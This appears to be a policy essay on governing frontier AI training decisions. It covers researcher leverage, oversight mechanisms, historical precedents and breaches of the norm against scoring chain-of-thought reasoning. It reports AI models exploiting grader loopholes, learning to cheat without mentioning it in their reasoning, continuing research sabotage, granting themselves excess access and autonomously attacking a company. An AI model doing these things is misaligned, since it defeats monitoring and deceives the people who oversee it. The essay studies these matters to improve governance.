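# Governing Consequential Decisions Made by a Few Hundred Frontier AI Researchers

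## How a few hundred people came to decide how frontier AI is trained

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its time. A handful of companies, mostly in the United States and China, build these models, and in each company a fairly small group of researchers and engineers knows how to direct the work. They choose what material a model learns from, which behaviour the training rewards and how good a test result has to be before the company goes ahead. By early 2026 almost a billion people were using general-purpose AI in their daily lives, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a scientific assessment by more than 100 independent experts. The consequences may reach well beyond these users. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, told prospective investors in October 2026 that its technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity",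 as Nolan reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (2026).

Nobody seems to have planned for so few people to hold so much influence. Angelo's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei expresses deep discomfort* (2026) quotes Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, as saying that power in the industry became concentrated "almost overnight, almost by accident". Part of the explanation is a bet that models would keep improving as developers gave them more computing power. Amodei and some colleagues came to believe this at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, where he oversaw research. In 2021 he and six others left to found Anthropic. The bet paid off, and developing a leading system from scratch now costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Few organisations can afford that, so few people get to practise the work.

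### How companies make a frontier model

A model is a large network of simple computing units, and its weights are the numbers that set how strongly each unit affects the next. A training run is the whole computation that sets or changes these weights. Before the first run, developers and data workers gather text, images and other material, much of it from the internet. They delete duplicates and filter out harmful content, sometimes including dangerous technical knowledge.

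Next, in pretraining, the model works through billions or trillions of examples, typically by predicting the next piece of a text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the prediction is wrong. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, this takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The result is a base model, which has absorbed a great deal of information but does not yet behave like a dependable assistant.

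After a model's initial training, developers shape its behaviour largely through reinforcement learning. The model produces outputs, a person or a program scores them, and the algorithm changes the weights so that high-scoring behaviour becomes more likely. In a programming task, for example, the model writes many attempts, an automatic test runs each one, and training strengthens the habits behind the attempts that pass. If the test has a loophole, attempts that exploit it also pass, and training strengthens that habit too. The same methods teach models to write out their reasoning before they answer. People and programs can read this written reasoning, which is called the chain of thought.

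Improvements in capability used to come mostly from making models larger. Since early 2025, they have come increasingly from training done after pretraining and from using more computing power when the model runs. This shift probably adds to the influence of the people who design the training tasks and scoring, because reinforcement learning requires someone to decide what counts as good, whereas pretraining depends largely on data and chips.

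Developers typically alternate between training and testing until the model meets their specification, so the people who test a model also help decide when training stops. CBS News' *Anthropic CEO warns that without guardrails, AI could be on dangerous path*, an account of a November 2025 broadcast, describes some of the work done at Anthropic. Logan Graham's Frontier Red Team checked whether each new version of Claude could help someone make a weapon of mass destruction, and how much the model could do on its own. Joshua Batson and his colleagues studied the activity inside the model to find out how it reached its decisions. Amanda Askell, one of the company's in-house philosophers, worked on its ethics and character. A known weakness of testing is that models increasingly distinguish a test from real use and may behave differently in each.

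A company can then use the model internally, often before any public release. This internal deployment is already substantial. In late 2025, Claude was helping to write 90% of Anthropic's code. The company then releases the model to customers, either through a service it runs or by publishing the weights for anyone to download, and continues to monitor and train it afterward. Outsiders know little about how most of the leading models go through these stages, and they know least about internal deployment.

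### How many people can do the work

In a Reuters article carried by the Gulf Times in May 2025, eight sources estimated the size of the elite group of AI researchers at anywhere from a few dozen to around a thousand. Naveen Rao, then head of AI at Databricks, has put the number who can train a frontier model at under 1,000. Socra's *The AI talents wars are just getting started* reposts an interview in which he discussed the hiring market at the end of 2024. But The Blaze quotes him as saying "only a couple hundred people in the world". Brookings' *Researchers United?*, an early-2025 commentary by a venture capitalist, gives the lowest of the well-known single figures. In it he recalls an accomplished technologist once telling him that "maybe 100 people" knew how to make a state-of-the-art model, and adds that the number has grown since.

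These are impressions from people who hire, invest in or compete for researchers, and none rests on a count. They also concern different skills, since making a state-of-the-art model is not the same as finding the next improvement. In August 2025, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave a far higher figure for the second skill. *Sam Altman says the AI talent war is a bet* (Ma, 2025) quotes his guess that "many thousands" of people, and probably tens or hundreds of thousands, were capable of the work. Altman had an interest in talking down the price of researchers his rivals were trying to hire. He was also describing people a company could find and develop, a different group from those who have already carried out a frontier training run.

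One available count covers a much broader group than the few hundred people who decide how frontier AI is trained. Carnegie Endowment's *Who's Ahead in the Global AI Talent Race?*, published in September 2026, treats authors at NeurIPS, a leading AI research conference, as the field's elite, and counts 25,677 of them in 2025. Peking University ranked first among institutions, a position Google had held three years earlier. The ranking is based on published research, and frontier companies keep much of their training work private.

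Company headcounts mislead in the same direction. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees on September 30, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Reached 5,300 Employees as Revenue per Employee Topped $6.6 Million* (2026), up from a little over 2,000 at the time of the CBS broadcast. Many of them work in sales, support, legal or administration. "A few hundred" is therefore a fair estimate of how many people can direct a frontier training run, but only to an order of magnitude. The best-known estimates are also becoming outdated, since they were made in 2024 and 2025 and the companies have grown quickly.

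### Decisive technical leverage

A group has decisive technical leverage over an outcome when few others can do the work, its members are hard to replace, and others cannot easily undo the result. Plenty of small groups do work on which many lives depend without having this leverage. For example, an airline can replace a pilot who refuses to fly.

Frontier researchers' skills are scarce at any given moment, but less so over a year or two. The research group Epoch AI points out that a small team of academics came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. After OpenAI released o1, the first reasoning model, several other companies soon released their own. Researchers also take what they know with them when they change employers. Scarcity gives the research community as a whole much more leverage than it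 gives the staff of any one company, because if one team declines to build something, another can probably build it some months later.

Pay is the best evidence that these people are hard to replace. Reuters' sources said that top OpenAI researchers regularly received more than $10 million a year and that Google DeepMind had offered packages of $20 million, at a time when top engineers at big technology companies averaged $281,000 in salary and $261,000 in equity. OpenAI offered a few researchers $2 million bonuses, plus $20 million or more in equity, to turn down a rival, and some had to stay only a year to collect the whole bonus. According to the Brookings commentary, these researchers are hard to replace because the work often calls for doctoral-level training, which takes years. But high pay is only evidence of what employers believe, and Altman thought some companies were chasing "a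 few shiny names".

Whether others can undo the result depends on how the company releases the model. A company can withdraw a model that runs on its own servers, but nobody can recall weights once they are public, and users can more easily remove the safeguards from a model whose weights they have. Even a closed model can pass on its abilities through distillation, in which a developer trains a second model on the outputs of the first. If a company uses a model only internally, outsiders cannot correct the model's flaws because they do not know about them.

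Many people would say the real power lies with executives and the owners of computing power rather than researchers. The Brookings author concedes much of this, noting that executives control budgets of hundreds of millions or billions of dollars for a single model, that perhaps no employee can stop a release alone, and that when people resign in protest, others take their place. Share ownership follows a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the document offering its shares to the public, gives a company of the seven co-founders 50.1% of the votes on general stockholder matters. Other employees receive a class of share that votes only on "certain limited matters".

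The argument about computing power is less conclusive. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI computing power at the end of 2025, and that the five best-supplied frontier developers together probably used less than half. Many chips therefore belong to organisations that do not make frontier models, which suggests that chips alone are not enough to make one. This does not prove that skill is what other organisations lack, because their chips may be spread among many owners or busy with other work.

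One reply to the objection is that staff can leave or refuse. After OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in 2023, employees threatened to leave together, and he came back. Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, recruited 20 OpenAI employees to her competing company before announcing it. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) describes researchers who openly criticise their employers' strategy and whose approval the companies need for any deal with government. Staff influence has limits, however, and Curi also reports that OpenAI fired three employees at the start of October 2026 for allegedly mishandling sensitive information.

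The reply is partly right. A threat to leave is more effective when many researchers make it at once, but a researcher who leaves for a competitor moves the capability without reducing it. The line between executives and researchers is also blurred, since Amodei was a researcher before he became an executive. The most defensible reading is that the two groups divide power. Executives decide whether to fund a training run and when to release the model. Researchers decide much of what happens in between, in detail that few executives could check for themselves. Rules that bind only one group would fail to cover a good part of the decision.

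### Norms, review and the right to decide

In the November 2025 interview with Anderson Cooper, Amodei said he was "deeply uncomfortable with these decisions being made by a few companies". When Cooper asked who had elected him and Altman, Amodei answered, "No one. Honestly, no one" (Rogelberg, *‘I’m deeply uncomfortable’*, 2026).

Cooper's question was about legitimacy, the right to decide for others, not the skill to decide well. Anthropic could have pointed to the roughly 60 research teams it had working on threats, safeguards and economic effects. That would have been a serious answer about skill, but it would not have answered Cooper's question. Having the right to decide doesn't guarantee skill either, since a legislature can legitimately set rules for AI training and may well set bad ones.

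Problems of skill and problems of legitimacy need different remedies, but proposals for governing AI often treat them as the same problem. An internal norm is a rule that members of an expert community hold each other to without legal force, such as refusing to publish dangerous results. Experts can adopt a norm quickly and understand what it forbids. But it depends on the compliance of people who may gain by breaking it, and outsiders cannot enforce it.

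In an external review, people outside the group making a decision examine it. They can catch errors that insiders miss or prefer not to mention. Reviewers need access, which companies mostly control, and competence, which is becoming harder to find outside the companies. Frazier (2026), in *Why We Opted Not to Work at the AI Labs*, warns that AI companies are drawing professors and students out of universities, and that society may lose the expertise to govern what those companies build. Even expert review does not by itself give reviewers the right to decide. A reviewer can find that a model is safe enough for a stated use without having the authority to accept the remaining risk on the public's behalf.

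Legitimacy has to come from elsewhere, usually from law and elected government, but these can be compromised too. Curi's sources say companies now see some regulation as inevitable and have focused on shaping it in their favour. Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, accused those publicising AI-run cyberattacks of wanting "regulatory capture", meaning rules that serve the firms they are supposed to restrain.

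The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company and can generally elect a majority of its board, which brings in some judgement from outside management. But the company created the trust, and Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees to overrule it if they act together. The trust is best understood as partial external review, and it gives the public no voice.

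### Earlier groups, and what can be learned from them

Small groups of experts have held this kind of leverage before. The group sizes below are the number of people who met, signed or voted, which sometimes differs from the number who could do the work.

| Year | Group | Approximate size | Decision at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1939–1940 | Nuclear physicists | Teams at a few laboratories | Whether to publish findings on nuclear fission |
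| 1942–1945 | Theorists working on the atomic bomb | About ten at first | Whether an explosion could ignite the atmosphere |
| 1945 | Franck committee, Chicago | 7 | Whether to advise against using the bomb on Japan without warning |
| 1974 | Molecular biologists | 11 signatories | Whether to call a halt to some experiments with recombinant DNA |
| 1975 | Scientists and others at the Asilomar conference | About 140 | On what conditions to resume those experiments |
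| 1997 onwards | Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee | 9 | What interest rate to set |
| 2012 | Influenza virologists | 39 signatories | Whether to pause work on making bird flu more transmissible |

How these episodes ended is a poor guide to how well they were handled, because the disasters in question are rare. Suppose an experiment has a 1 in 100 chance of catastrophe and a committee reviews it first. Of 100 such experiments, 99 will end safely even if the review is worthless, and all 100 will if it removes the danger entirely. A safe ending therefore favours the view that the review worked by a ratio of only 100 to 99.

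A better test is whether the mechanism changed what was done, and whether the change can be traced to it. Evidence could be a dropped plan or an altered design, with minutes, letters or drafts connecting the change to the mechanism. Tracing the change is usually the harder part. In 2026, OpenAI moved from resisting regulation to backing a transparency bill in Illinois and, very late, an auditing bill in California. Employees told Curi that they had helped bring this about. A company spokesperson credited what OpenAI was seeing in its own technology, while people close to the AI companies pointed to a political backlash. The change is clear, but this evidence doesn't show how much of it the researchers caused.

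A mechanism can pass the test without being beneficial. In a model of technology races by Stafford and colleagues, spending on safety can raise the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy less mature systems sooner.

Researchers disagree about how much such history can teach us about AI. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons from nuclear technology. Critics of the comparison emphasise that inspectors can find and measure nuclear material, whereas software is easy to copy and hard to detect. They also note that governments controlled nuclear work from early on, while private companies lead in AI, and that Hiroshima produced broad agreement about the danger of nuclear weapons, while there is so far no such agreement about AI.

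Hatz accepts these differences but argues that the comparison is still useful. It provides concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry between states. It makes ambitious proposals possible to discuss, because statesmen once seriously considered placing atomic energy under international control. It also provides warnings, such as the Baruch Plan of 1946, which would have handed dangerous nuclear activities to an international body. The plan failed, according to one account Hatz cites, because the Soviet Union saw it as an attempt to cement American dominance. Other countries might likewise reject a plan for AI that locks in one country's lead.

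Hatz's case is sound within its limits, but her method of selection favours it. She included only works that set out to derive insights for AI from the nuclear domain and that made recommendations, so most of the writers had already decided that the comparison was worthwhile. The works also interpret early nuclear secrecy differently, and although their findings are compatible, a policymaker could take quite different advice from each. Katja Grace found that the physicist Leó Szilárd's efforts to keep fission research secret had limited or ambiguous success. Toby Ord stressed the Soviet spies who got through wartime security, and concluded that AI developers should not put off safety work in the hope of keeping a lead. Zaidi and Dafoe thought that secrecy could damage both deliberation and trust.

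Some of the limits apply to any historical case. Nobody can rerun 1939 without Szilárd, a single episode is weak evidence of a general pattern, and the surviving record may be biased. Drawing on biology and central banking as well as physics enlarges the sample but does little about the bias, since historians are more likely to notice experts who raised an alarm than experts who kept quiet. It is therefore safer to use precedents to raise questions than to make forecasts, and the most useful question is usually what a mechanism depended on. Rules for recombinant DNA, for example, could be enforced through the public grants that paid for much of the research. Frontier AI companies pay for their training runs mainly with private money, so anyone who wants to copy those rules has to find another way to enforce them.

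## Listing the training decisions that need governing

Anyone who wants to govern frontier training first has to decide which choices to examine, because there are far too many to examine them all. Most of the choices that shape a model are made weeks or months before its release, even though release is the obvious decision to examine because it has a date and a public announcement.

A practical way to draw up the list is to follow one model from first plan to daily use and ask, at each stage, what someone could have chosen differently. A choice belongs on the list if the alternative would have changed what the model can do, how it behaves or who comes into contact with it. Someone inside the company can check the list against records of changes to the scoring programs, the data filters and the permissions for using unreleased models. An outsider has to rely mainly on risk reports and system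 cards, the documents companies publish about a model's testing and safety.

Decisions to leave something alone are easy to miss. In its risk report on Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic wrote that it had deliberately not corrected certain behaviours, including whistleblowing, because it had not done the analysis needed to correct them soundly. The public has some interest in whether an AI model reports its users' suspected wrongdoing, and Anthropic settled that question for the time being when it left the behaviour uncorrected. Mistakes are also easy to miss. Nobody chooses them, but they change the model's weights as deliberate choices do.

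### The main classes of decision

Starting a larger training run commits the most money and probably gets the most attention from executives. Very few people may understand at first what a run makes possible. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026), now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls the results in mid-2023 that convinced him the company could scale up the training of reasoning models. He spent that night at the office with a colleague, wondering how to alert people to the significance of what they had seen. OpenAI released its first reasoning model more than a year later.

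A larger training run can build on an existing base model. The Chinese company Moonshot AI appears to have built Kimi K3.1 Pro on the same base as its predecessor. Maier (2026) reports in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* that the company put substantially more computing power into reinforcement learning across hundreds of kinds of task. A rule that counted only the computing power used in pretraining would have missed the increase.

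The choice of what reinforcement learning rewards is less visible. Engineers build environments, which are sets of tasks with a program or another model to score the attempts, and each environment reflects a view of what counts as success. Anthropic checks its environments for loopholes before training and fixed many, but it still trained Mythos Preview on some faulty environments. It also monitors training for loophole-seeking. When staff tested a key part of this monitoring on realistic examples, it flagged about 90% of them often enough to count as a severe problem. In one example it did not reliably catch, the grader accepted a wrong answer because the model stated it so confidently.

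A related choice is whether the scoring program can read the chain of thought, a detail of the code that engineers can easily get wrong without noticing. Developers also decide what dangerous material to leave out of the training data, and they write down the values they intend a model to have.

Using a model internally before release is a separate decision. Anthropic has acknowledged that it did not know how much risk Mythos Preview posed when it first used the model internally. It found the most worrying behaviour during this use, in complex settings, rather than in its tests. In response, it added environments that penalised behaviour such as destructive workarounds and the model giving itself more access than it should have. Companies publish little about this stage. According to its contents list, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has at most a page on internal deployment and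 more than 25 pages on how well people can monitor the model's reasoning.

Researchers may never make a single decision to hand research over to AI, because they can delegate one task at a time. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) concluded that AI had not significantly accelerated the company's AI research from end to end, although some components were becoming automated with people still involved. Delegation also depends on whether the model does the work faithfully. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, testers had models continue work that already contained small acts of sabotage against the research. An early version of Mythos Preview actively continued the sabotage in 12% of cases and a later one in 7%, compared with 3% for Claude Opus 4.6.

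### Four questions for ranking them

Nobody can govern all these classes equally closely. Four questions help to rank them.

Whether a training decision needs governing depends partly on whether it can be undone, who bears the harm, whether an outsider could detect it, and how many people must agree before it takes effect. Withdrawing a model does not always undo a decision, because other models may have learned from its outputs. A company has good reason to be careful with risks that fall on itself, and less reason when they fall on strangers. If outsiders can't detect a decision, neither public criticism nor law can do much about it. Requiring more people to agree creates more chances for someone to object.

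The answers in the table are judgements about a typical company that keeps its weights private, except where the entry mentions publishing them.

| Decision | Can anyone undo it? | Who bears the harm? | Could an outsider detect it? | How many people must agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting a larger run | The company can stop the run, but not unlearn what it found out | Potentially everyone; investors if the run merely fails | Partly, from chip purchases and electricity use | Several executives and research leaders |
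| Choosing what reinforcement learning rewards | Only by further training, which may not remove the habit | Users and anyone the model's actions reach | Outsiders may see the behaviour but rarely its cause | Often one engineer or a small team |
| Scoring the chain of thought | Only in part, since later models may learn from this one | Everyone who relies on monitoring, including the company | Not without access to the scoring code or its records | One person, or nobody if it is a mistake |
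| Leaving dangerous material out | Yes, by adding it later; a decision to keep it in is final once the weights are public | Victims of misuse if it stays in; legitimate users if it goes | Tests can show a missing skill, but not why it is missing | A data team, plus managers if scores fall |
| Writing down intended values | The text is easy to change, but the model needs retraining | Users, and people who hold other values | Yes, if the company publishes the text | A few authors and executives |
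| Using a model internally before release | Staff can lose access, but the model's past actions remain | Staff first, then outsiders if the model acts beyond the company | Hardly ever | A few managers |
| Handing research to AI | With difficulty, as people lose practice and models build on one another | Potentially everyone | Hardly ever | Nobody formally, if researchers delegate task by task |

The first two questions concern how much harm a bad decision would do, and the other two concern how likely somebody would be to catch it. A decision needs the closest governance when it would do serious harm and nobody would be likely to catch it, so the classes should be ranked by that combination rather than by adding up the answers. Internal use and handing research to AI come near the top. Starting a larger run could do as much damage, but more people have to approve it and outsiders can see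 some signs of it.

Scoring the chain of thought is harder to classify. It probably does little direct harm with today's models, but it can damage one of the main tools for noticing other problems, and a single careless line of code can cause that damage.

### The norm against training on the chain of thought

Suppose developers give a model one point when its code passes a test and subtract one when its written reasoning mentions cheating. An attempt that passes by cheating scores zero if the reasoning mentions it and one if it doesn't, the same as an honest solution. Honest solutions are rare on difficult tasks, so training strengthens silent cheating, even if the model has no plan to deceive anyone. If the scoring program does not receive the reasoning, the scores do not directly favour leaving the cheating out of it.

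A model can hide only so much in this way. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains that the standard design of language models forces any sufficiently long series of reasoning steps through the written text, which works as a kind of memory. A model therefore has to write out its reasoning on hard tasks, and it tends to do so on easier ones even when it doesn't need to. Penalties probably reduce this optional writing more than the necessary writing, so a simple shortcut is more likely to disappear from the text than a complicated plan.

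The norm grew out of work at OpenAI. *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (Baker, Huizinga and colleagues, March 2025) used one model to read the reasoning of another as it tried to make code pass tests. This caught cheating far more effectively than watching actions and outputs alone, even when the monitoring model was the weaker of the two. OpenAI's summary of the work described two loopholes that the model had discovered during training and that affected nearly every environment. Baker and colleagues warned against penalising the reasoning that revealed the cheating, because a model under too much of this pressure kept cheating and stopped mentioning it.

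Korbak and colleagues brought the warning closer to a shared position in July 2025. Their paper's 41 authors include staff of OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and the UK government's AI Security Institute. They asked developers to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, publish the results and consider them when deciding whether to train or deploy a model. If the reasoning became harder to read during training, a developer might go back to an earlier version of the model.

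The paper does not contain a ban. It accepts that a developer might reasonably give up a little readability for a large improvement in the model's behaviour, and it raises the concern that firm commitments could rule out better safety methods. Yet by September 2026 some people were treating readable reasoning as a firm limit. *Why are AI safety experts alarmed* (Kahn, 2026) quotes Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, calling it "one of the few redlines that exists in the AI industry". This may be partly because readable reasoning had proved useful. In July 2026 several OpenAI models autonomously attacked the company Hugging Face, and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network told Kahn that reading their chains of thought was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened.

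#### Known breaches

All three leading American developers have breached the norm. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* lists three cases at Anthropic. During the training of Claude Opus 4, the company seems to have been unclear about whether it wanted to avoid the practice. Near the end of Opus 4.6's training, a technical error exposed the chains of thought in fewer than 0.01% of samples. A separate error let scoring code read the reasoning in about 8% of Mythos Preview's reinforcement learning episodes, and also affected Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Anthropic has said it does not know whether this error significantly changed how Mythos Preview reasons.

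In the same article, Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit, applauded OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem. Redwood's staff are about as well informed as outsiders can be, but they were wrong, and OpenAI later disclosed that it had occurred. Redwood's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* reports that the problem affected 1.5% of training attempts for one model, GPT-5.4 Thinking.

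The clearest evidence of harm comes from Google. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026), whose first author also co-wrote the 2025 paper with 40 others, describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the model's written reasoning. Openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes Google's full report as finding that signs of shortcut-taking in the solutions themselves rose by 26%, so anyone relying on the written reasoning would have wrongly concluded that the problem had more than halved.

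In a comparable run after Google stopped the scoring program from seeing the reasoning, the mentions stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the change. But Google saw the effect in only one small run, which did not contribute to any model it released, so the size of the effect may be quite different elsewhere.

#### Who found the errors, and who could have

The passage that Cheng quotes describes a run that Google went back to analyse, but not how anyone first noticed the mistake. Hardly anyone outside Google could have noticed it, because there was no released model to test and the evidence was in the company's own code and records.

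OpenAI found its breach through a deliberate search, but only after it had trained the models. It built a system to detect this kind of scoring automatically and ran it over earlier training. Outsiders played a larger part in the Opus 4 case, where METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, helped Anthropic clear up the confusion.

Outsiders are getting better at detecting symptoms. A team at OpenAI (Guan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) released much of the data and code the company uses to measure how well people can monitor a model's reasoning, and the UK AI Security Institute has measured this for GPT-6 Astra. But such tests are sometimes developed late. Cheng points out that Gemini 3.1 Pro was unusually good at controlling what appears in its chain of thought, and that no outsider knew this at its release because the relevant test did not yet exist.

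A good test result may not settle the matter either. OpenAI's measure of monitorability barely moved during the affected training, and Redwood's reviewer thought that the company's evidence removed about 80% of the additional concern. His remaining concern was a case the measure would miss, in which a model mentioned a dangerous goal in one attempt out of a thousand and the scoring taught it to stop mentioning it. The overall measure would stay the same, but researchers would lose the sign they most needed. Judging how likely this is requires knowing how much reinforcement learning OpenAI had done, which the company treats as commercially sensitive.

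#### Whether it is the right norm

Some researchers doubt that a ban on scoring the chain of thought achieves its purpose. Training on final answers can also change the reasoning that precedes them, since the same weights produce both. A new model may pick up evasive habits from an older model if it is trained on that model's outputs. Redwood's reviewer therefore thought it was a mistake for activists or company staff to focus too heavily on chain-of-thought scoring.

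The opposite approach is to train for readable reasoning. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) rewarded models for reasoning that helps a reader predict their behaviour, and found improvements in models both with and without degraded reasoning. It did not establish how well the gains would survive further training or deliberate attempts at evasion. If they do survive, a blanket ban would forbid a useful remedy.

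The two positions are partly compatible, because penalising a model for what it admits is different from rewarding it for being informative, although both involve scoring the chain of thought. A sensible norm would forbid such penalties and require anyone who tries such rewards to say so and publish the results. It would also have to cover accidents, which account for most of the known breaches.

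### What Moonshot paid to make Kimi worse at hacking

Companies can seldom say how much performance they gave up for a safety decision, but Moonshot could. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company removed material about cyberattacks from the training data before releasing the model in October 2026. The model then scored 81% on a hacking test instead of 90.5%.

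A loss of 9.5 percentage points is a real concession from a company that competes on test scores, and it also makes the model less useful to security staff who use such skills for defence. But Moonshot gave up about a sixth of the improvement it could have had over its previous model, which scored 33%, so the new model is still far better at hacking than the old one. Much of the skill probably comes from general programming ability, which no company would want to remove.

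Moonshot's decision to curb K3.1 Pro's hacking ability matters more than it would at a company with private weights. AsiaOne's *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026) describes K3.1 Pro as an open-weight model, so Moonshot cannot correct a mistake by withdrawing the model. Others may be able to restore the ability through their own training, though they would have to find the training material and pay for the work.

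Moonshot made this choice alone and announced it voluntarily. Maier noted that until the weights came out, nobody outside the company could check its numbers. Even with the weights, outsiders can confirm the 81% but not the 90.5%, which comes from a version only Moonshot has. Still, the published figures are useful to regulators and rivals. Another company would find it difficult to argue that removing such material would ruin its model when one of the strongest open-weight developers has done it and lost less than ten points.

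### How a small choice escapes a release process

A typical release process begins with a nearly finished model. Staff test what it can do, compare the results with the company's capability thresholds, and decide which safeguards it needs. The error in Anthropic's scoring code would be hard to catch this way because it may not have made the model more capable, and so may not have moved it closer to a threshold. Its most likely effect was on the reasoning that evaluators read to learn why a model behaved well. Two models went through release with the error before it carried over to Mythos Preview.

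Google's accident shows a different gap, because a process built around releases would not have prompted anyone to review a run that never led to a product. Yet the accident was an ordinary engineering mistake, and the same mistake in a larger run could have affected a model with many millions of users.

Outsiders can also learn of deliberate choices too late. Just before OpenAI released Astra, the press reported that the company had built part of the model with "recurrent depth", a technique that saves computing power by repeating some of the model's internal processing. These repeated steps do not appear in the written reasoning. According to Kahn, several safety experts were less worried about Astra itself than about other companies copying the technique and taking it further. Pachocki replied that OpenAI had limited its use of the technique to keep the reasoning readable, and promised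 more details later. He may well be right about Astra, but the objections came days before the release, when changing the design would have meant retraining the model.

Such choices have to be checked when they are made. For the chain of thought, one named person could be responsible for approving any change to what the scoring code can read. Redwood suggests testing directly whether the reasoning affects the score, by altering it in a sample of attempts and leaving everything else the same. It estimates that a process to catch most faulty environments before training would have taken a couple of person-weeks to set up.

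Even a crude audit would probably have found the error. If 8% of attempts are faulty, a random sample of 100 has only about a 1 in 4,000 chance of containing none. But the same sample would have had less than a 1% chance of including the earlier error in Opus 4.6, which affected fewer than one attempt in 10,000. For errors that rare, a company needs automatic checks on every environment, and outsiders need to know that the company runs them.

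## Estimating the danger before going ahead

Automatic checks can show that a training run is going as its designers intended, but someone has to judge beforehand whether the run is safe to attempt. The people best able to judge this are usually the ones who want to go ahead.

Before the first atomic bomb test, the first nuclear reactor and two large particle colliders, physicists tried to work out whether their own experiments could cause a catastrophe. They could reason from well-tested laws of nature, which AI developers cannot do, yet some of their safety arguments still contained serious mistakes.

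### Whether a bomb could ignite the atmosphere

In 1942, about eight physicists at Berkeley, California, were studying how an atomic bomb might behave. Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth* reproduces an interview in which one of them, Hans Bethe, recalled Edward Teller asking what such a bomb would do to the air. Air is mostly nitrogen, and two nitrogen nuclei that collide hard enough can react and release energy. If that energy heated the surrounding air enough to cause more reactions, the reactions might spread through the whole atmosphere.

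J. Robert Oppenheimer, soon to head the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos, was worried enough to tell his superior, Arthur Compton. Bethe checked the idea. Nuclei repel one another because they carry positive charge, and he found it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to react. Nautilus' *The Day Oppenheimer Feared He Might Blow Up the World* adds that Bethe found unjustified assumptions in Teller's calculation. Teller and Oppenheimer soon accepted his answer.

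Teller later had Emil Konopinski go through the problem in detail at Los Alamos. LA-602, the report by Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Teller, compares the energy that burning air would gain from nuclear reactions with the energy it would lose. The loss comes mainly from electrons, which give off radiation as they pass close to nuclei. Air is so transparent to this radiation that it escapes without heating the air nearby. A reaction can spread only if each newly heated region produces energy faster than it loses it, and the three physicists found no temperature at which this would happen.

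Nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei react with each other, so they deliberately exaggerated the danger. They assumed that every collision caused a reaction and released 17.7 million electronvolts, the most they expected from any common reaction. Energy losses still exceeded gains, although at extreme temperatures the ratio fell below three to one. Reaching those temperatures would have taken bombs larger than 1,000 cubic metres. In that much hot air, escaping radiation would also collide with electrons and carry off even more of their energy.

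The argument is strong because it rests on basic physics and assumes the worst wherever the facts were unknown. But *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* (Kent, 2003) points out that the report mentioned a "distant probability" of some more complicated kind of burning, and called for further work because the argument was complex and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis. The report did not give a numerical probability of catastrophe.

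The weaknesses were timing and secrecy. Inside Science's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* dates the report to 1946, the year after the first bomb test, though Bethe insisted that physicists had settled the question before the test. Bethe (1946) addressed the public's worries in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, but the report stayed classified until 1973, so outside physicists could not check the detailed calculation for 27 years.

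### Compton's "three in a million" and the Chicago reactor

The best-known number in this story comes from an interview with Compton that the novelist Pearl Buck published in 1959, not from the report. Compton told her that accepting Nazi rule would have been better than risking "drawing the final curtain on mankind". By Kent's account of the interview, Compton had decided to stop the bomb tests if the chance of a global catastrophe exceeded three in a million, and the calculated figure was slightly lower. Horgan gives the figure as one in three million, nine times smaller.

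Nobody could have derived either number from LA-602. Bethe wrote in the 1970s that Buck had "completely misunderstood" Compton. When Kent asked Bethe through an intermediary in 2000, Bethe suggested that Compton had made the figure up "off the top of his head", and said it was far too large. Kent thinks Compton probably did give the figure, because he never corrected it. This is reasonable but weak evidence, since Compton died in 1962 and had only about three years to object. If Kent is right, the number shows how much risk Compton would accept on everyone's behalf, but it is almost no evidence of how much risk there was.

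Compton had already accepted a risk on other people's behalf in 1942. Enrico Fermi's team was building the first nuclear reactor at Stagg Field, the University of Chicago's sports ground, in a crowded part of the city. Fermi's calculations gave reasonable assurance that the chain reaction would stay under control. UChicago News' *Race to the first nuclear chain reaction* reports that Compton told Fermi to proceed and did not inform the university's president, Robert Maynard Hutchins. Compton explained that Hutchins, a lawyer by training, "was in no position to make an independent judgment of the hazards involved". He added that Hutchins could only have said no, and that this would have been the wrong answer.

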